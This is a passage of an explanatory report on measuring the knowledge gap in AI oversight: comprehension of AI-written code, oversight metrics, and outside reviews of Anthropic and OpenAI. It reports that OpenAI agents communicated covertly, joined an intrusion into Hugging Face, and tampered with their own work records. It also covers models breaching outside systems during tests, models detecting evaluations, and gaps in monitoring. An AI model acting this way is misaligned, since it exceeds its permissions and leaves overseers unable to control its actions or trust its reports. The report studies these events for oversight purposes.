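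Most of these indexes compare countries, but a knowledge gap in oversight is usually between officials and developers. A proposed AI Power Disparity Index would compare such groups directly. For example, it would describe a technology company's power over a government by listing the company's resources, the ways it can use them, which government actions it can influence and by how much, and the costs to each side. Expert panels would use the Delphi method to choose the indicators and the rules for missing data. In this method, panelists answer separately, see a summary of everyone's views, and answer again until the results settle.

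The different aspects of power that this index covers may not add up to a meaningful total, so the plan is to publish a profile of each relationship as well. The index has no scores yet, and it would measure power instead of understanding. For example, a government that passed a strict law it didn't know how to apply would gain formal power without learning anything.

### Do higher scores mean better oversight?

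Nobody seems to have tested any index of this kind against the quality of oversight. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) states that it does not directly assess whether governments' measures achieve their aims. Independent statisticians checked how its methods affected the results. Such a check can show that a ranking holds when the weights change, but not that the top-ranked regulators catch dangerous systems more often.

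The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* cites the AGILE Index as evidence of a gap of more than 40 points between high- and middle-income countries in their capacity to implement regulation. But the index's average scores for governance instruments are 58 for high-income countries and 38 for middle-income countries, a gap of 20 points. One of the dimensions may show a larger gap, but most of the indicators in the governance instruments pillar record whether strategies, bodies and laws exist, not whether anyone has the skill to carry them out.

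A proper test could use the exercise suggested earlier, in which officials look for flaws planted in safety reports. Researchers would compare each regulator's results with its index score and the separate counts of staff, money and access. They would have to adjust for national wealth, because richer countries generally score higher on the AGILE Index and may also have better regulators for other reasons. With only 20 regulators, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the exercise might miss a weak relationship. It could still show whether any of the counts is a useful guide to what officials can do.

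## Indicators of understanding inside AI companies

Most measures of the knowledge gap treat the developer as the best-informed party. That assumption becomes less safe as AI systems take over more of the developers' own work. If a company's engineers no longer know in detail how their systems work, the gap between them and a regulator could shrink even if the regulator learned nothing. Both would be further from knowing what sound oversight requires, and an official who interviewed the engineers would get poorer answers.

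### How developers can lose track of their own work

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when AI companies use AI to do their own research and development. They define oversight of that process as understanding it and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets (oversight achieved). A company's ability to achieve oversight (oversight capacity) depends on its understanding and on resources such as staff time and monitoring tools.

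Suppose a team ought to check 700 AI-written changes a week, could check 500, and actually checks 400. The oversight gap is 300 changes. Managers could close 100 of it by insisting that people do the checks they have time for. Closing the other 200 would take more staff, better tools, or people who understand the code well enough to check it faster. A test of the team's knowledge might help explain why the team can't check those 200, but it wouldn't explain why people skip the 100 they have time for.

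Automation could widen the gap by leaving people with less understanding and more to check. Staff who stop writing code and running experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and AI may produce results that people can't follow, for instance because the results use new mathematics. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may be careless under time pressure. In an extreme case, a handful of people could decide whether to build dangerous systems, with few colleagues in a position to object. There would also be more to check, because AI can produce experiments, code and decisions faster than people can. If AI progress speeds up, each decision to train a new model could matter more.

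Chan and colleagues also give reasons the gap could narrow. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. AI could also make fewer mistakes than people, help build better checking tools, and take over routine work, giving researchers more time for oversight. But researchers might spend that time making models more capable instead, which would add to the work that needs checking.

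Chan and colleagues compare AI with high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without writing machine instructions. Few programmers read those instructions, and this rarely matters because the compilers that produce them seldom make mistakes. Losing detailed knowledge does little harm if something else checks the details reliably, but whether anything does this for AI-written work is an empirical question.

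The amount of work to check has grown sharply at Anthropic. Engineers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day into the company's main code repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post by the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If each change took five minutes to read, reading them all would have taken 26 people working eight-hour days in May and more than 300 in September.

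### Do developers understand code that AI wrote?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood three short programs. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and read only the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know about this test in advance.

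| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error, adjusted for skill and task | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People who used AI did worse at finding errors than people who wrote the code themselves, but better than people unfamiliar with it. The gap between AI users and people who wrote the code themselves was about two-fifths of the gap between the other two groups when measured by the share of errors found, and about a sixth when measured by the adjusted time per error. The last column is also relevant to outside reviewers, who nearly always start with unfamiliar code.

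Participants needed about 10 minutes less to write a program with AI and only 30 seconds more to search it for errors, so the loss could be worth accepting. But each program was a single short function, and the test came soon after the writing, when people still remembered much of what they had done. Several participants expected the difference to grow with larger tasks. Participants also didn't use the time they saved to check more. Screen recordings showed about the same amount of testing with and without AI, and ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

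Self-ratings were more useful here than in most of the surveys described earlier. People who rated their understanding of a program one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per error. This fits the earlier finding that people judge themselves more accurately on a specific, familiar task. However, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated both programs they had produced the same.

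*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect among 54 computer science students who built a simple web game. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. Those who pasted in the task description or automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand the least.

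Balepur and colleagues found that the accuracy of the games students built with AI was almost no help in predicting how well the students understood them. Students' background knowledge and the kind of AI they used explained about 40% of the variation in comprehension scores, and adding the game's accuracy raised that only to 42%. Among students who used the agent, weaker programmers produced games as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood them less. A regulator therefore can't infer from a company's working software that the company's engineers understand it.

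Other experiments have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. A smaller study they cite, with 21 people, found no major difference. All of these studies used short tasks, and the two described in detail used models much weaker than the best agents of late 2026. Better agents might improve people's understanding by writing clearer code, or reduce it by giving them less reason to read the code.

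Accounts from working developers suggest that some of them know they are giving up an understanding of their code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely. Teams put off understanding the code because it works, and some then ask an AI agent to find the fault when it breaks. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a student who needed to change such code found even its simplest syntax hard to follow. Survey respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected to review much more AI-generated code, but the study concludes that checking whole solutions instead of single lines need not mean understanding less.

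InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to a post by the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. That was probably true of most large software projects before AI, so the statement alone is not evidence of a decline in understanding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This remark is harder to interpret, and it can't show how common the experience is. There seems to be no published test of how well the staff of a leading AI company understand the AI-written code they are responsible for.

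### What a company could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Seven relate most directly to how people oversee AI's work, and the table gives the researchers' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Metric | Part of oversight it tracks | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI use | Capacity | High | Low |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | High |
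| How researchers spend their time | Achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects by level of review | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the work | Demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Capacity, achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| What AI may do without approval | Demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

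Another metric measures how often a company's safeguards catch AI systems that testers have told to misbehave. The remaining six are AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI with people and human-AI teams on those tasks, tests for misaligned behaviour, improvements in computing efficiency, the division of computing power between activities, and computing's share of research spending. These six mainly measure how much AI can do or is doing, although the misalignment tests also indicate how much oversight it needs.

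Staff surveys are the easiest to run. A company can ask its researchers how much time AI saves them on each kind of task, including reviewing AI-generated work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. People may also forget to report time saved on a task they no longer think of as their job. For oversight, differences between tasks matter more than the total. If researchers wrote code four times as fast but reviewed it only twice as fast, unreviewed work would pile up unless they spent more of their time on review.

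A survey of high-stakes decisions, such as approving a large training run, would include questions about what part AI played in each decision and how people checked its contribution. AI might have drafted the options, recommended a choice that people adopted with little change, or pointed out a risk that changed the outcome. A company could add these questions to the form managers already complete when they approve a run, but it would first have to decide which decisions count as high-stakes. Researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI. The answers also wouldn't measure whether the decision was good.

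Software could record how researchers divide their time between their own work, directing AI and reviewing its output. This would be more objective than asking them, but employees may reasonably object to having their screens monitored. The software also can't measure attention, since a researcher who has a file open for an hour may not be studying it. Review time is an imperfect measure of understanding even when researchers are paying attention, because an expert might find a problem in ten minutes that a novice would miss in a day.

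The incident metric counts attempts by AI systems to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a weakness in the code or manipulating test results. The company would record how staff discovered each attempt, what damage it did, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A higher count may only reflect better recording, as with the incident counts in the AGILE Index.

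Companies can easily get headcount from personnel records, and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn. A fall in headcount could mean that fewer people are available to check AI's work, but it could also follow a funding cut or a change of strategy. A stable headcount could be falsely reassuring. Chan and colleagues warn that numbers might stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for a few essential tasks. They also suggest tracking researchers' performance, because AI tools might make a few researchers far more productive than the rest.

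Permission lists set out what AI systems may do and when a person must approve it. The Claude Code team has published something close to one for its own code. An automated classifier assigns each change to a risk level. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest need two. A second classifier can call for an extra human check. Chan and colleagues caution that approval may be a formality in practice. The classifiers could also misjudge a dangerous change, so that no one but its author sees it.

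None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether researchers understand their own systems. The staff survey relies on self-reports, and headcount is a proxy like those used for regulators. A company could test understanding directly with the error-finding task that Oertel and colleagues used. Each quarter, it could plant harmless faults in copies of recent AI-written code and record how many the responsible engineers find. The results would be easier to interpret than most of the metrics above. However, they would cover only code, and staff also need to understand experiments and training runs.

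### Counting defects by level of review

The defect metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record whether and how thoroughly people reviewed each item, what defects it had, how serious they were, and when someone found them. It would then compare defect rates at different levels of review.

In an invented example, AI writes 1,000 changes in a month, and people review 400 of them. After release, 2% of the reviewed changes turn out to be defective, compared with 5% of the 600 unreviewed ones. Later, AI writes 3,000 changes a month, but people still have time to review only 400.

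| | 1,000 changes | 3,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in reviewed changes (2%) | 8 | 8 |
| Defects in unreviewed changes (5%) | 30 | 130 |
| Total defects | 38 | 138 |
| Overall defect rate | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's code is as good as before and the reviewers are just as careful, yet there are more than three times as many defects. A company that published only the two rates would seem to have changed nothing. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the number of defects, but not back to 38, because 60 would remain even if people reviewed all 3,000 changes.

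Reviewed and unreviewed changes may differ in other ways, so the table does not establish that review reduces defects from 5% to 2%. Managers might send the riskiest changes for review. If the 400 reviewed changes would otherwise have had a defect rate of 8%, or 32 defects, the reviewers prevented 24. If managers instead picked simple changes that would have had a 2% rate anyway, the reviewers prevented none. To measure the effect of review, a company could choose at random which of its lower-risk changes people review, and compare the defect rates.

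Defects are also easier to find in work that someone has examined. If only half of the 30 defects in the unreviewed changes had been found by the end of the quarter, the recorded rate would be 2.5%, hardly worse than the rate for reviewed changes. The date of discovery therefore matters. A defect in a scientific analysis may take years to emerge, and experts may disagree about whether it is a defect.

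No company seems to have published this metric in full. The nearest figures come from the Claude Code team, which tries to minimise the time people spend on review without increasing reverts (changes it has to undo) or incidents (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Claude writes about 90% of the code. According to @IT, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

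This is evidence that less human reading need not mean worse code. But the number of reverts may not have fallen, even though the share did. A team that went from 1,000 changes with 5% undone to 2,000 with 3% undone would have gone from 50 reverts to 60. The share could also have fallen because the team deals with mistakes in other ways, since many faulty new features can be switched off without undoing the change. A breakdown of reverts by number of human approvals would be more informative, but the selection problem would remain because the riskiest changes get the most approvals.

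Reverts would not reveal a loss of understanding either. According to @IT, the team sees code review as a way both to find problems before release and to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. Automated reviewers can take over the search for bugs. But if nobody else reads a change, its author may be the only person who knows about it, and if an agent wrote it, even that person may not know it well.

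Automated reviewers also miss many bugs. Anthropic estimates that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. People had missed these bugs, so catching a third would still be a useful gain. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54% after the company introduced automated review. The increase could mean that AI reviewers find more problems, that they comment more readily, or that the code had more problems.

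The software blogger paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is from the same model family as the model that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects for unrelated reasons, only 4% get past both, but up to 20% can if the reviewers share blind spots. In paddo's own projects, a second model, sometimes from another company, checked Claude-approved changes 51 times and found a serious bug 29 times. One programmer's logs are weak evidence about Anthropic, whose process uses many agents and tests, but the company could easily run the same comparison.

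### Who should see the figures

Companies have reasons to keep some of these figures private. Records of AI's role in major decisions could reveal a company's strategy, and a detailed permission list could show an attacker where nobody is checking. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest sharing the most sensitive metrics only with selected people, such as outside auditors or key government officials.

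They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of computing power and computing's share of research spending, which governments could collect as industry-wide totals. Staff surveys are the least sensitive of the seven oversight metrics, and companies may publish good results voluntarily to attract recruits. Companies could probably also publish time records in broad categories and a summary of permissions, such as whether AI may change production code without approval. Independent researchers can estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. It is harder to decide who should see defect rates, because they could embarrass a company and competitors may define a defect differently. They should probably go first to an auditor who can inspect the underlying records.

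Industry totals protect companies but considerably weaken oversight. If five companies report 20 subversion incidents between them, each may have had four, or one may have had all 20. A regulator would want to respond very differently in the two cases. Totals are better for tracking industry-wide trends, such as whether AI's role in major decisions is growing.

For now, companies decide what to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The state laws described earlier require summaries of risk assessments, which a company could write without calculating any of these metrics. Anthropic has published more than most, but many of its figures measure how much AI does rather than how well people oversee it. For example, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code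 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says overstates the productivity gain.

Even simple figures need careful definitions. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while *When AI builds itself* puts the figure at more than 80% for May 2026. The higher figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only code merged into production. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines an earlier version of the 90% claim and advises readers to check the exact wording, because people often misinterpret statements on the subject by Anthropic's chief executive.

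Outsiders also need a way to check the numbers. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its use of AI for fear that the government would intervene. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or run the staff surveys themselves. METR has already used internal data to estimate how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. By the time a rise in defects shows that a company's staff have lost track of its code, the people who could have explained that code may have moved on to other work.

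## Case studies of oversight with and without inside access

Outsiders can check a company's figures only if they can see the records behind them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside researchers that access. The researchers' reviews cover only a handful of questions at two companies, but unlike surveys and staff counts, they make it possible to compare conclusions drawn from public evidence with those drawn from private evidence.

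### What a change of mind measures

Suppose a reviewer reads everything a company has published about how it monitors its AI agents, and estimates a 20% chance that the monitoring would miss serious sabotage. After reading the company's private records, the reviewer raises the estimate to 50%. The system and the reviewer's expertise haven't changed, so the 30-point increase directly measures how much the public was missing. The estimates also show whether the gap affects a decision. A regulator that demands better monitoring whenever the chance is above 40% would do so only after seeing the private records, while one with a 60% cut-off would not do so in either case.

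The method measures only the difference between the public record and what the reviewer saw. If the estimate doesn't change, the private evidence may have matched the public evidence, or the company may have withheld the most damaging evidence.

A well-calibrated reviewer can't predict which way private evidence will move their estimate, because they would already have adjusted for any predictable change. If the private evidence keeps turning out worse than expected, companies are probably publishing selectively and reviewers aren't discounting enough for it.

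Ideally, a reviewer would write down the first estimate before opening the private files. The 2026 reviews had other purposes, so they allow only rougher comparisons.

### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The part on misalignment (models pursuing unintended aims) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

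In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for the evaluation group METR. They read the full internal version but had no other inside information. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

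The private version changed Jurkovic and colleagues' view of Anthropic's monitoring in particular. After reading examples withheld from the public, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the public version, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring did not cover every use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it, but left out the specifics to keep them out of search engines and training data.

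The missing examples therefore mattered for judging the monitoring but did not change the conclusion about overall risk. Similar gaps may matter more in the future, because as models become more capable, the argument from their limited abilities gets weaker and the conclusion depends more on the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback but changed no conclusions. The veto right could still have influenced how the reviewers first worded their criticism, and outsiders cannot measure that effect.

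The risk report also covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

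Anthropic's public statement is equally consistent with a factor of 1.2 and a factor of 1.97. A reader who thought every value between 1 and 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.5. The precise wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

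METR (2026) had been more critical of the equivalent section in February's risk report, finding that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In November, five days after the later review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the filing does not show whether METR was right about July.

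### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper than either review. It took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's list of what its staff saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, code statistics and Anthropic's own analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic held back a small number of items.

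METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated rate of progress on Anthropic's combined benchmark index from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. This difference almost entirely reflects the effect of lacking inside access, but it is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

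A looser comparison, between earlier expectations and METR's conclusion, suggests a larger gap. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some of the difference may reflect events since then.

Private evidence can also mislead. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model felt, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This need not contradict METR's figure of 2. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of a project and doesn't help with the other half, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. But an outsider who saw only the staff survey could have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

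METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. A reviewer who had left halfway through might have sincerely reported a different conclusion.

### What the public could check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

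Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a weaker reason to withhold the details from a regulator that can keep them confidential, as with other trade secrets.

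Earlier reviews had less of this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes.

Giving reviewers deep access can leave a knowledge gap between them and everyone else. METR's staff learned a great deal that had been known only inside Anthropic, but everyone else has to take their word for most of it. This requires more trust than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group with the same access might have read it differently.

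### The Hugging Face inquiry

The inquiry into OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 is easier for outsiders to follow, because the investigators could publish more of what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

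The researchers established that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained altered entries. The researchers found only small alterations but could not rule out having missed others.

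The three visits to OpenAI show how conclusions can change with access. OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 records found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample can't show how common the intrusion was, because agents that took no part were less likely to be included. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 records, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

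The researchers substantially revised their report after each return visit. For example, they had thought one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. If they had ended the inquiry on schedule, they would have misunderstood part of how the agents were organised.

Even with the larger set, three people could not read more than a thousand extremely long records in six days. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI said its researchers had also lost access to the main model involved, so in that respect the outsiders may have been no worse off than the developer.

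The inquiry's scope limited them more. It covered only events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did but much less about whether OpenAI had controlled them properly, which a regulator would most need to know.

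OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, states that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's analysis and that the company engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

Preparing for an outside review can also show a company what it has missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found three cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. While gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth case in a set of records the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Anthropic had held evidence of the fourth case since January but did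 not learn of the case until August. A measure that treated the company's knowledge as complete would have counted only three of the four incidents unknown to the public.

### Telling the government first

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the US government information that they withheld from the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government before the announcement, and they did not publicly name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

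Security researchers often delay publication in this way because announcing early could help attackers more than defenders. But the delay left most people unable to judge how serious the discovery was. They could look for indirect signs, such as the US National Security Agency's advice three days earlier that the most sensitive networks should speed up their move to newer encryption standards. If the discovery prompted that advice, the government knew at least three days before the public did.

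The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, judged the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat. The agency's judgment is better evidence than the companies' word alone, although it doesn't help the public judge how dangerous any particular system is.

Some officials apparently had both the access and the expertise to understand the discovery, while most legislators, regulators and companies that depend on the affected systems did not. But the AI companies knew about the weaknesses before any official did, and the government's knowledge depended on their willingness to report. Measuring the knowledge gap only between AI companies and the public would miss these differences.

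### Six arrangements compared

These cases involve only two companies in a single year. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements using six questions from political theory. Rost had earlier applied the same questions to superintelligent AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026).

Rost rates each answer on a four-point scale. "Strong" means that working institutions meet the requirement, and "adequate" means that only minor gaps remain. "Strained" means that existing mechanisms can't fix the weaknesses without reform, and "failing" means that no working mechanism meets the core requirement. The columns below run from the smallest difference in capability between the AI system and its overseers to the largest, except for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Rost includes only as a possible model for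 AI.

| Question | Sentencing tools in US courts | US regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | Companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could those subject to decisions reasonably accept the reasons for them? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Can an independent body get information, demand answers and impose consequences? | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
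| Can outsiders correct or stop the system? | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Can affected people contest decisions? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Is authority held at the right level? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Can the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

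Rost argues that disclosure helps less as the difference in capability between an AI system and its overseers grows. A widely used sentencing tool predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers do. Its methods are a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess them if a court ordered the company to reveal them. By contrast, some advanced models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an evaluator with full access to such a model might still not know what it will do in normal use.

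As Rost points out, a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works. But people need some understanding to contest a decision or judge the reasons for it. A knowledge gap should therefore weaken those functions more than the power to stop a system, although a regulator still has to know when to use that power.

The ratings offer limited support for the claim that oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. Leaving out the IAEA, the columns have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings. If these five counts were put in random order, their rank correlation with the capability ranking would be at least this high about one time in 15. If the voluntary commitments are also left out, the chance rises to one in four.

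Rost acknowledges that he chose the cases himself and was the only rater, and that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline ratings. Changing one rating in each of the first three columns could give all three a count of 2. The voluntary commitments also involve both the most capable AI systems and the weakest institutions, so either could explain their poor ratings. Rost notes that ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit about as well. Medical regulators handle quite sophisticated AI with little strain, which suggests that good institutions can make up for at least some of the difference in capability.

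Rost's distinction between kinds of secrecy is more useful than the ranking. Anthropic's redactions in November belong with the trade secrets, since more people could check METR's conclusions if they saw the evidence. The Hugging Face inquiry is closer to the other extreme, because the agents had tampered with some of the records. But he may be too pessimistic in concluding that disclosure doesn't solve the problem in such cases. The records revealed the tampering, and the researchers could compare them with the agents' messages. Records of what models did outside a test may still be informative even when the models behave differently in tests, if someone protects the records and has time to study them.

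### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic had already committed to admitting outside evaluators. McCandlish said the METR assessment, which was separate from that commitment, illustrated why such evaluators are a good idea.

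Permanent evaluators could avoid several of the problems in these cases. They would not have to reconstruct events in six days, and they would know enough about a company's records to ask for any that the company had overlooked. They could also check the 14 company metrics against the underlying data and study internal deployment as it happened instead of relying on quarterly summaries.

The main worry is that companies would choose which reviewers to admit and what those reviewers may publish, as they largely do now. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may request an external review of the risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, but not xAI or Mistral, two of the three lowest scorers in the Transparency Index.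 Companies that already disclose more may also be more willing to admit reviewers, in which case published reviews would make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

Invited reviewers also have to think about being invited back. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and admitting the pressure counts in their favour, but a reviewer with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future access.

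Amodei's proposal could therefore be an improvement if the law decides matters that companies now control. A regulator could appoint the evaluators, set the minimum scope of their work and receive an unredacted copy of every report. Companies could still keep trade secrets out of the public version. If companies picked and paid the evaluators themselves, the law might do little more than extend the present arrangement to every company. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large companies might well find the requirements easier to meet than smaller rivals would, but this depends on which companies the law covers.

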